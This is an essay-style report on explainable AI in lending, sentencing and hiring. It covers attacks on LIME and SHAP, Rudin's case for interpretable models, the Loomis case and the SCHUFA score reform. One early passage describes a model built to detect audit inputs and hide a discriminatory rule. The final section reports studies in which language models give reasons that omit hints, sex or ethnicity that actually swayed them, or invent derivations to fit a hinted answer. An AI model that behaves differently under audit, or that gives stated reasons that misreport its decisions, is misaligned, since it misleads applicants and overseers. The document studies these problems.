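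1. a detector that separates realistic files from invented ones;
2. a discriminatory rule, which the system applies to files that look real;
3. a harmless rule, which it applies to files that look invented.

The analyst mostly sees the results of the harmless rule, so the explanation describes that rule, but the system applies the discriminatory rule to real applicants. Using data that included the COMPAS records, the researchers counted how often the explanation methods ranked each input among the top three.

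Researchers were still working on defences against the same attack in 2025, for example in *SHLIME*. Counterfactual explanations are also vulnerable. Günther and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Slack and others showed that an adversary can train a model whose counterfactuals are unstable.

These are laboratory demonstrations, and a lender that tried this would take a considerable risk, because an investigator might find the detector in its software. The trick also doesn't hide the outcomes, so anyone with the lender's records could still compare approval rates by race. But an auditor who had only the LIME or SHAP results could give a discriminatory lender a clean report.

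### Who chooses the explanation?

An organisation can get a flattering explanation without using a deceptive model. Suppose the applicant believes that the bank refused her because of her postcode. The bank's analyst can try several methods, reference groups and neighbourhood sizes, and the bank can send her the result that gives the postcode the smallest share. Every figure in the letter would be correct. She couldn't easily show that the bank should have used another method, because even the practitioners Krishna and colleagues studied had no principled way to choose one.

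For the removals company that recommended only men, one version of SHAP attributed the recommendations entirely to sex, and another attributed only half to sex. The company would presumably prefer to show a court the second version because it makes sex look less influential.

The bank also chooses the model, so if two models predict equally well, it can pick the one whose explanations look better. Checking the explanations later would not reveal that the bank had a choice.

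This matters much less when the person who chooses the explanation also bears the consequences. A developer who picks a flattering explanation leaves a fault in his own product. In a dispute, the bank benefits if the explanation hides a fault, and the applicant can't test the explanation because she has only her own file and result. Bordt and co-authors concluded in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts. European law requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", but CK, the Austrian phone customer, could challenge the account she received only because it contradicted the agency's actual profile of her.

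An applicant can also use the choice of explanation method against the bank. Afroogh and colleagues point out that some explanations make a model appear to depend on race when it depends on something correlated with race, such as age. An applicant's expert with access to the model could look for a method that produces this result. Afroogh and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations are less faithful for some groups than for others and tend to be least accurate near the line between acceptance and refusal. Borderline applicants may therefore get the worst explanations, though they probably have the most reason to dispute a decision.

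A bank could reduce the suspicion by committing to a method and a reference group before anyone complains. This would stop it from tailoring the explanation to a case, though it might still have picked a method that generally favors the bank. A better safeguard would be to let the applicant's expert choose and run the methods, provided the bank's expert could reply.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

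A deployer that must explain its decisions still has to choose an explanation method. Sovrano and colleagues tried to find which methods come closest to what the AI Act requires. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, and a legal expert among them judged which properties each article calls for. They concluded that Article 86, which covers the right to an explanation of a decision, calls for five. The explanation should contain no irrelevant inputs, miss no relevant ones, stay stable when the case changes slightly, resist manipulation (which they consider only partly required) and name few inputs.

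The table lists four of the methods, including Anchors, which produces short if-then rules meant to hold for similar cases. The totals for DiCE and LIME follow from the published ratings and formula.

| | Nothing irrelevant | Nothing missing | Stable | Hard to manipulate | Few inputs | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
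| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

The score is the average of faithfulness (the first two columns), robustness (the next two, with manipulation at half weight) and brevity, each as a fraction of the maximum rating. SHAP gets 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.80. It also ranks first for the articles on instructions to deployers and on technical documentation.

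The arithmetic makes the results look more precise than the ratings justify. Sovrano and colleagues rated the methods from the literature, without running them on any model, and they say that the ratings only make sense relative to each other. The ranking didn't change when they shifted the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they don't report a similar test of the ratings, which involve most of the judgement.

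SHAP's 4 for resisting manipulation looks generous given the work of Slack and colleagues, although SHAP would still lead with 0.73 if that rating fell to 1. Its 5 for missing nothing relevant, one of the two faithfulness properties, is also debatable, because an input can get a share of zero even when the applicant cannot pass without changing it, as happened to credit history in the invented example. The faithfulness ratings matter more to SHAP's rank, because with a 3 for both it would score 0.67 and drop just behind Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues themselves limit the 5s to exact Shapley values, and analysts often use approximations.

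A more basic problem with applying the scores to Article 86 is that the article is about the whole decision, while SHAP covers only the model's output. The study can help an engineer shortlist methods. Its authors claim no more than that, and they warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

### The case for keeping them

Few critics want developers to give up these methods. Afroogh and colleagues, who think the field needs replacing, accept that the methods have mostly benefited developers who use them to find faults. They object to presenting the same output to everyone else as an account of how the system decides.

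Developers are better placed because they can check what an explanation suggests. When LIME showed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", a developer could remove the word from the data, retrain the classifier and see whether it got worse. If the explanation had been wrong, the developer would have lost only some time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other tests.

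This defence also has limits. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to guessing on some tasks, including spotting inputs that make a difference, and a heat map that stays the same when the network is randomised can't help anyone repair it. Developers can follow up anything suspicious they find in an explanation, but they learn little from finding nothing suspicious.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose making explanations safer for people who can't check them by having providers attach an explanation card, which states what the recipient can and can't conclude from the explanation.

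In one example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her she would need $14,000 in it. She works out that with a raise she could save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 would also be enough, and that being two years older and earning more won't matter. She may also assume that the same advice applies to people like her. These assumptions can all be false even if the bank's statement is true. For example, a complex model may accept her at exactly $14,000 and refuse her at $15,000, and she can't tell whether the bank uses such a model.

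The card would fill this gap. The researchers wrote one for a model trained on old German credit data, where the advice was to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. According to the card:

- any amount above 100 marks would also do;
- the advice fails if the applicant opens a current account;
- her housing and other loans make no difference;
- a new job or another dependant might change the result;
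- applicants under 26.5 with no current account and less than 100 marks in savings would get the same refusal and the same advice.

An applicant who received only the first sentence of advice might well have ruined her chances by opening a current account along with the savings account.

A second card is for doctors who use SHAP with a model that predicts heart disease. In one example, the SHAP values on a chart rise with age even though the model would predict a lower risk if the patient were older. This happens because changing the age also changes the shares of the other inputs. To draw the card, the provider takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, varies each one's age and records how much the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest change. If they are far apart, the doctor knows that she can't rely on the chart to show how age affects the model's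 prediction.

Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could use the cards to help meet their duty to instruct deployers under Article 13 of the AI Act, and that deployers could use them in explanations under Article 86. They also prove that adding a large enough region of stability to an uninformative explanation makes it informative, in their mathematical sense.

The cards are a good idea, but nobody has yet tested whether they prevent misunderstandings, and the one for doctors requires some skill at reading charts. Each method and each use needs its own card design. The loan card describes a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions, so the provider can easily compute exactly where the advice stops applying. For a large neural network, the provider might find only a tiny region where the advice holds, or might have to estimate the region. The card would then at least warn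 the applicant not to rely on the advice.

Cards commit the bank to claims that someone can test, although the bank still chooses the method, the counterfactual and the model. If a bank writes that any amount of savings above 100 marks is enough, and then refuses an applicant who has 120 and has changed nothing else, she can show that the statement was wrong without seeing the model. The bank could reply that it has since replaced the model, so a card for someone who plans to reapply in two years should also state how long the bank will stand by it.

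## Could high-stakes decisions be limited to models people can read?

Explanation cards try to make explanations of opaque models safer to use. A more radical answer is to stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for this, which a journal published in 2019. It runs roughly as follows:

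1. Post-hoc explanations of an opaque model are sometimes wrong, and the people who receive them can't tell when.
2. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because people can read the calculation itself.
3. For most high-stakes decisions, a carefully built interpretable model is about as accurate as an opaque one.
4. Organisations should therefore use an opaque model for such decisions only if no interpretable model does as well.

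Rudin points out that a judge or credit officer often knows something the model doesn't, such as that a crime was unusually brutal, and can't sensibly adjust a score for it without knowing what the score already includes. Rudin also argues that long lists of inputs make mistakes more likely. COMPAS, the secret program that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of files will contain an error. That is an argument for short models, though, because a readable model with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

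Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might need an opaque model, but she had not come across such a task.

### Three kinds of readable model

The invented credit score gave 82 points for a high income and a long credit history, 60 for the income alone, 50 for the history alone and 40 for neither. The pass mark was 75. Three kinds of interpretable model could replace it:

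- A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top. One is enough here: if the income is high and the history is long, approve, and otherwise refuse.
- A points system awards small whole numbers for a few facts. Here an applicant could get one point for a high income and one for a long history, and the bank would approve anyone with two.
- An additive model works out a separate contribution for each input and adds them up. The closest fit here is the formula that LIME gave with a wide neighbourhood, which is 37 points plus 26 for a high income and 16 for a long history.

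All three make the same four decisions as the original. The additive model's scores (79, 63, 53 and 37) are each off by 3 points, but a high income now adds 26 points for everyone. The applicant can rely on that figure, whereas the SHAP value of −26 would have misled her.

If the bank raised the pass mark to 80, the additive model would refuse the person who scores 82 in the original model. It cannot represent that income counts for more when the history is long. Many recent additive models can include a few such combinations, and with 12 extra points for having both a high income and a long history, the sum 40 + 20 + 10 + 12 reproduces the original exactly. When inputs vary by degrees, the model has a curve for each one, and a reader can look up what any income adds to the score. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used program that learns such curves from data.

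Experts drew up by hand many of the points systems used in medicine, criminal justice and finance. That doesn't guarantee the best accuracy, according to *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026). A computer can also derive a points system from records. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It adds points for earlier arrests and for being 18 to 24, and subtracts one point for being 40 or older.

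| Points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 24-year-old man with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, has a score of 2 points and a predicted risk of 73.1%. On his 25th birthday, his score drops to 1 point and his predicted risk to 50%. His behaviour won't have changed that much overnight, but he and his lawyer can at least see the jump and object to it.

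To find a short model, the computer looks for the one that minimises

```
share of past cases it gets wrong  +  λ × number of rules
```

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so researchers have had to find ways to rule out most of them without trying them. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables of data and found that the ones that aim for very short models take much longer to train. They call this an "interpretability tax". The extra training time matters little to a bank that trains a model once and uses it on thousands of people.

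Interpretability is also a matter of degree. Understanding depends on the reader, so Billa and colleagues used features such as the size of a decision tree as a stand-in for readability. Rudin warns that older tree-building programs may use 200 conditions where five would do. Few applicants could follow a tree that large, although researchers usually count it as interpretable.

### How much accuracy does readability cost?

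Rudin's most striking evidence is a rule list for predicting arrest within two years:

```
IF       age 18–20 and male                  predict arrest
ELSE IF  age 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences    predict arrest
ELSE IF  more than three prior offences      predict arrest
ELSE                                         predict no arrest
```

A program called CORELS found these rules in records from Broward County, Florida. On the same records, the rules flagged about as many of the people who were later arrested as COMPAS did, and about as many of those who were not.

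This comparison is a weaker test of premise 3 than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison suggests that courts gain no accuracy by using a long, secret questionnaire, but it provides little evidence about complex models. Rudin also cites studies in which complex models predicted reoffending no better than interpretable ones.

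Larger comparisons partly support her for tables of data in which each column has a meaning, such as age or income. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tables, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability after 68,500 runs. On a collection of tasks that involve predicting a number, *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) ranks the EBM above XGBoost, a popular opaque model that combines hundreds of decision trees.

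Other results show interpretable models predicting less well. Researchers often measure the difference by AUC, which for a credit model is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model reached 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, so the opaque model would put 17 more pairs in every thousand in the right order. The same study recommends keeping the opaque model and explaining it, because predictions reconstructed from the explanations were nearly as accurate as the model's own. That is a fair answer to Rudin if the aim is to describe the model on average, but an applicant needs the explanation of her own case to be right. Explaining an opaque model also adds a step that can go wrong, which an interpretable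 model doesn't need. In this study, the obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed every explanation, a mistake the researchers caught during development.

Lenders have long had a reason to prefer complex credit-scoring models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which combinations of many models gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. A gain of that size would noticeably reduce a large lender's losses. It would also help some applicants, since a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes training an opaque model, using post-hoc explanations to find the inputs that mattered most, and then training interpretable models on those inputs alone. It reports that this removed over 80% of the inputs without reducing accuracy.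 Applicants never see these explanations, so an error in them could make the model less accurate but wouldn't mislead an applicant about a decision.

The size of the gap also depends on which interpretable model researchers try. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network designed to be readable and compares it with other models on seven tables of data. The results for three of the tables are below, scored from 0 to 1 with equal weight for every category.

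| | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost (opaque) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Second table | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| Third table | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

On the third table, a decision tree recovers most of the accuracy lost with logistic regression, so testing only logistic regression would exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model. On the second table, even the best readable model is much less accurate than models people can't read.

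Opaque models are also still improving. *TabFM* (2026) describes a large model that is trained in advance on many tables and needs no tuning for a new one. Its developers report that it beats tuned tree models and most other rivals on a standard set of 51 tables. The published rankings are based mainly on how often it wins, and a bank would need to know by how much. Still, a readable model that matched the opaque models of 2024 may not match those of late 2026.

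Models people can read probably lose much more accuracy on images and free text than on tables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep neural networks generally do best where data is plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones. A table already separates facts into columns, but a single pixel of a breast scan means nothing on its own because a tumour can appear anywhere. An additive model with a curve for every pixel would therefore be useless in practice, even though people could technically read it.

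Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages with images, but she thinks image models can be made somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy, for example by having them compare a new case with similar past ones. Such a model might show a radiologist the earlier scans that a new one resembles. The radiologist could judge whether the scans are alike, but still couldn't follow how the network measured the resemblance.

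When the evidence is text, an office can sometimes extract the facts first and then apply a model people can read. For example, a caseworker could read a disability claimant's medical report, record that he can walk 50 metres, and enter this in a points system. If a language model extracts the facts, that step is opaque, but the claimant can check the extracted facts against the report.

### What an accuracy test can miss

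In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But one of the readable rules that another program learned from the same records was that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals treated them intensively, and a hospital that followed the rule might have sent them home instead.

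The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. It had presumably learned the same pattern, and they feared it had learned others that nobody could see. In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had worked on the network, returned to the data with colleagues and fitted an additive model. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried, and it showed the effect of asthma as a separate term that doctors could correct.

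An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this fault. The test records came from the same hospitals, so a model that rated asthma as protective scored better than one that didn't. Correcting the asthma term would make the model safer but slightly lower its measured accuracy. This weakens any argument for opaque models that relies on a small lead in AUC.

Someone with access to the network could also have found the problem by running it on the same patient with and without asthma. The advantage of a readable model is that doctors can notice an error they did not think to test for, provided they read the model and know enough medicine to recognize the error. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes a new kind of readable model, warns that its rules may reflect bias or quirks in the data, and that nobody should treat them as causes without checking with experts in the field.

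### Could the law require readable models?

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid an opaque model where an interpretable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The stronger rule would need a definition of "equally well". If any lead counted, a provider could justify an opaque model because it scored 0.917 against a readable model's 0.900, or led by much less. A regulator would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for readability, and the answer should differ between a loan and a cancer scan. Rudin worries that too broad a mandate would drive companies away from fields where machine learning could help.

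The weaker rule looks more workable, but a provider that wants to sell an opaque model has little reason to build a strong interpretable alternative. Billa and colleagues found that no interpretable method is reliably best at sorting cases into two categories, such as people who will repay and people who won't, and that the features of the data don't predict which method will work best. A provider could therefore test a single weak method and report a large gap between it and the opaque model. Regulators could prevent this by requiring tests of several methods, or by letting outsiders try to match the opaque model on the same data.

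Under either rule, the welfare office would find it hard to justify using an opaque model to decide the disability claim it refused, since most of the relevant facts fit in a table. The hospital could probably justify using one to analyze the scan.

### A secret score at sentencing

Companies also have a commercial reason to resist such a limit. Rudin points out that nobody would pay for each use of three short rules. The owner of COMPAS, then called Northpointe, treated the tool's method as a trade secret, which Eric Loomis challenged in Wisconsin.

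Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

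Loomis argued that the secret score violated his right to due process because he couldn't check its accuracy, it was based on the behaviour of a group, and it took his sex into account. An expert witness testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

Wisconsin's supreme court ruled against Loomis. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) reasoned that he had seen the same COMPAS scores as the judge and could dispute them with other evidence. He could also check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, including his 12 earlier arrests. The two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used sex, because its method was secret. Bradley held that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

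The court did set limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Each report that contains the scores must also warn the judge of five things:

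- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- It compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developer intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

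These warnings and limits did not give Loomis the formula. A judge who is warned to be careful with a score but doesn't know how it was calculated can hardly tell how much to discount it. The limits are also easy to satisfy after the fact. The sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted that he had given it "little or no weight", although he had cited it when ruling out probation. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

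A readable score might not have shortened Loomis's sentence. Given his record, the three-rule list would almost certainly have predicted another arrest. But he would have known why, and he could have argued that his earlier arrests were weak evidence of what he would do in the future. The judge would have seen that the prediction ignored the seriousness of the current crime, which Rudin says is also true of COMPAS. Everyone could have seen how the score used sex, because it appears in the first rule. The court could also have judged better how far to trust the score. Studies cited in the opinion put the predictive validity of COMPAS between 0.50 and 0.73. If these are AUC values, as is usual for such tools, the lowest is no better than guessing, and a rule list that matches COMPAS does not predict very well either.

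### A credit score that people can add up

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the 2023 ruling on when a score counts as a decision, launched a readable points system to replace its six separate scores for different industries. The agency holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country.

SCHUFA calculates the new score from twelve criteria. Each contributes a number of points, and the total lies between 100 and 999. According to Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, the previous method used about 250 pieces of data. He gives the points for one criterion, which is whether someone has failed to pay a debt:

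| Payment record | Points |
|---|---|
| No payment problems | 264 |
| Problem resolved more than two years ago | 152 |
| Problem resolved a year ago | 135 |
| Problem just resolved | 100 |
| Problem unresolved | No score at all |

People can see their score and data for free in an online account. Several enquiries within 28 days count as one, so comparing loan offers lowers the score less than it used to. For checking points, the criteria in a person's own account are a better source than a summary. Huertas's list of the twelve criteria, for example, omits the age of a person's current address, which is the subject of at least one complaint.

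For the first time, consumers and companies see the same score. SCHUFA used to show consumers a score that served as a general guide and differed from the scores lenders relied on. CK, the Austrian phone customer, had encountered a similar mismatch.

The benefit depends on lenders switching to the new score. When SCHUFA last gave figures, about 25% of the companies that bought its industry scores were using it, including eight of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expected about 50% of customers and 25 of the top 100 to be using it by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before switching, and both kinds of score will remain available until the end of 2028. Until then, a bank may still use an old score that the borrower can't see, even if she can see her new one.

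SCHUFA says that its new score predicts defaults well and that tests by its customers confirm this. Huertas still advises lenders to check whether twelve criteria are enough or whether they need more data or their own models. If many lenders add their own models, the readable score will become one input to a decision that is as opaque as before.

The reform suggests that a company can publish how a score works and still sell it. Lenders can't reproduce SCHUFA's score from the points table alone because they would also need its records. A company whose only asset is its formula, which is how Rudin describes the company behind COMPAS, has more to lose by publishing it.

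### What people complain about when they can see the points

SCHUFA says that 83% of people stayed in the same rating class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. Some of those who lost out went to Germany's consumer advice centres, whose national federation, vzbv, analysed the cases from March to May 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (vzbv, June 2026) describes particularly striking cases in detail. It states that they can't show how common such problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. The cases do show what kinds of objection a readable score leaves open.

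Some people still couldn't understand their score. One man had moved up under the old system and fell sharply a day later under the new one. Others asked SCHUFA what had changed and received a general description of the method. The new points explain the new score but not a drop from the old one, because the two systems measure different things. Telling people that their behaviour had not caused the drop would have helped more than giving them another list of criteria.

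Other complaints concern the data. A man who wanted to correct the recorded age of his address had to provide a certificate from the registration office, which he would have had to pay for. He never learned where SCHUFA had got the date. The readable score let him see which entry to dispute, but he still needed a cheap way to correct it.

The most revealing complaints come from people who understood a criterion and rejected it. A 22-year-old objected that he lost points for having a short history, which he could hardly avoid at his age. Someone else asked what his home had to do with his finances. Another had never needed a credit card and didn't see why people who had lived on credit for years should score higher. A man with more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts got 695 points.

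SCHUFA could answer some of these people with statistics. If people who have held a credit card for 15 years default less often, that criterion helps predict defaults, which would justify the score as a forecast. But the 22-year-old objects to getting a lower score because other young people default. Publishing the points can't settle that dispute, but it lets him raise the objection and gives consumer groups and legislators a specific rule to attack or defend. Under the old method, he might not have known that his age and short history were the problem.

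A published score also changes how people behave. Some people told the advice centres that they felt pressure not to switch banks or phone providers because they might lose points. Paying off a debt to gain points makes someone a better risk, but keeping an unnecessary credit card or an expensive bank account doesn't. If SCHUFA rewards people for keeping such cards and accounts, they may pay higher fees to protect their scores, and the criterion may then predict less well.

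Even someone who accepts every criterion can't tell from the points why a lender refused her. The man with 695 points knows how SCHUFA calculated his score, but not what score a particular bank requires or how it weighs his savings. SCHUFA says that banks use various data, including its score. vzbv lists as an open question how consumers can find out how the score affects whether they get a loan or a phone contract. From November 2026, Germany's new consumer credit rules should let borrowers ask the lender about this. A customer refused a phone contract, as CK was, will still have to rely on the GDPR and may first have to show that the score was decisive.

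## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

SCHUFA had to replace its scoring method before people could see how it reached a score. Getting an explanation from a language model seems easier, because anyone can ask for its reasons and get them in plain sentences. Employers increasingly use language models to screen CVs, and researchers have tested them on loan files and medical cases.

The way language models produce text is a reason to doubt their explanations. A model writes one word or part of a word at a time, each time running all the text so far through its network and picking a likely continuation. Suppose it has recommended rejecting a candidate, and a recruiter asks why. The model runs the same procedure on the CV, the recommendation and the question, and writes something that fits all three. This explanation is new output, not a record of how the model produced the recommendation.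 *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such an explanation is unlikely to reflect real introspection, because the process that writes it has no information about how the model made its prediction.

That is probably too strong, since the network can reuse some results it computed earlier in the text. But the explanation need not draw on them. Researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 and found that the network combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. When they asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* as a case where the account leaves out part of the real method.

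A chain of thought differs in that the model writes it before the answer, so the reasoning is part of the text from which the model computes the answer and can change that answer. But the CV is also part of that text, and the answer may depend on something in the CV that the reasoning never mentions.

### One CV, two names

Researchers can test for such omissions without looking inside the model. They change part of the input, see whether the answer shifts, and check whether the stated reasons mention the change. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how an auditor might test an employer's model that writes a few lines of reasoning and then recommends an interview or a rejection.

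1. She takes 1,000 CVs and makes two copies of each. They differ only in the first name, which is a man's in one copy and a woman's in the other.
2. She runs all 2,000 copies through the model. In 950 pairs, both copies get the same recommendation. In 40 pairs only the woman gets an interview, and in 10 only the man does.
3. She works out whether this could be chance. If the name made no difference, the 50 mixed pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would happen about once in 40,000 tries.
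4. She reads the reasoning in the 50 mixed pairs. In 45 of them, neither copy's reasoning mentions the name or the candidate's sex. It might praise the woman's eight years in one job as loyalty and criticise the man's as a lack of variety.

A woman's name raised the chance of an interview by 3 percentage points (40 minus 10 in 1,000). Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have missed this effect nine times out of ten.

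A single pair of applications proves little, because language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs. A rejected man who applies again under a woman's name and gets an interview may just have been lucky. For the same reason, the auditor can't tell which of the 50 candidates the name affected unless she runs each copy many times.

### From exam questions to job applications

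Turpin and co-authors published an early test of this kind in 2023, using multiple-choice questions. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team ordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The pattern never appeared in the models' written reasoning, which contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

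Those models are long out of date, and companies have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two of these by adding a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C". The models usually gave the suggested answer, and would often have chosen a different one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a related example, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but the researchers traced its internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value.

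*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one, since any short text leaves out most of what happens in a large network. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful according to other tests. When models had more room to write, they mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. The paper concludes that leaving out the hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, though it doesn't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. This is a good reason not to read the 25% as the share of honest explanations. But if the factor missing from a job applicant's explanation is her race, an incomplete explanation hides it from her as well as a false one would.

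*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports the tests closest to real decisions. Seven language models, mostly from 2025, decided on CVs for a software job and on invented applications for loans and university places. Another language model suggested which characteristics might matter and edited the CVs and applications to strengthen or remove them, producing pairs to compare. The researchers reported a characteristic if it shifted decisions by more than chance and the models cited it in their reasoning in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

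| Task | Files | Characteristics that helped applicants without the reasoning usually citing them |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | Being a woman (5 of 7 models), a Black-sounding name (5), speaking Spanish (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | Being a woman (5), better English (3), minority ethnicity or religion (2), a formal tone (2) |
| University places | 1,500 | Minority ethnicity (4), being a woman (3) |

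The shifts were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning for the rejection described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, while its reasoning for the approval described the same ratio as acceptable given his creditworthiness. Across all 2,500 files, applicants from minority religions were approved 3.7 percentage points more often, and the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

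Every effect of sex or ethnicity favoured women or minorities. That may not hold for other jobs or models, and the researchers warn that the edits may have changed more than intended. But the explanations are a problem whichever group is favoured, because the man whose loan application failed would still have read a sensible paragraph about his debts.

Mentioning a characteristic doesn't show whether it affected the decision either. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up demographic details far more often than the other models. It mentioned one characteristic related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, it typically noted the detail and called it irrelevant. The researchers counted such a dismissal as a mention, so a model could call race irrelevant, shift its decisions by race anyway, and not appear on their list.

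A test that finds no bias may still have missed some. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, their method caught 85% of the hidden preferences, and it can only find preferences for characteristics it tests. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 neutral CVs from Singapore into 4,000 versions that suggested different ethnicities and sexes through languages, hobbies and volunteering. Models could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, so removing names from CVs isn't enough to hide it. Tan, Khoo and colleagues also report that asking the models for explanations may make the bias worse, so an employer who asks for explanations can't assume that the decisions will stay the same. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes a much larger audit, with 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real job postings.

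### Taking away the stated reason

A researcher can also run the test in reverse, by changing a fact that is decisive according to the model's reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. *Position* (2026) suggests that this approach could also help train models to give more faithful reasons.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to answer 150 questions from a US medical exam and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. Then they removed those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time. It changed less often when the original answer had been correct (21.2%) than when it had been wrong (39.8%). The researchers see this as a sign that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and add plausible reasons afterwards.

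Many of these cases could have a more innocent explanation. If a patient has three clear signs of a disease, a doctor who hears about only two will make the same diagnosis, although all three are good reasons for it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that no single factor looks necessary when each of several would be enough. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the missing concept. When Bolla and colleagues merely reworded the questions, the models changed between 10% and 51% of their answers. A model that is unsure changes its answer easily, which could explain why the reasons for wrong answers seemed more faithful. The 23.3% could therefore be too low or too high. The researchers also say that the test measures how the output responds, not what happens inside the model.

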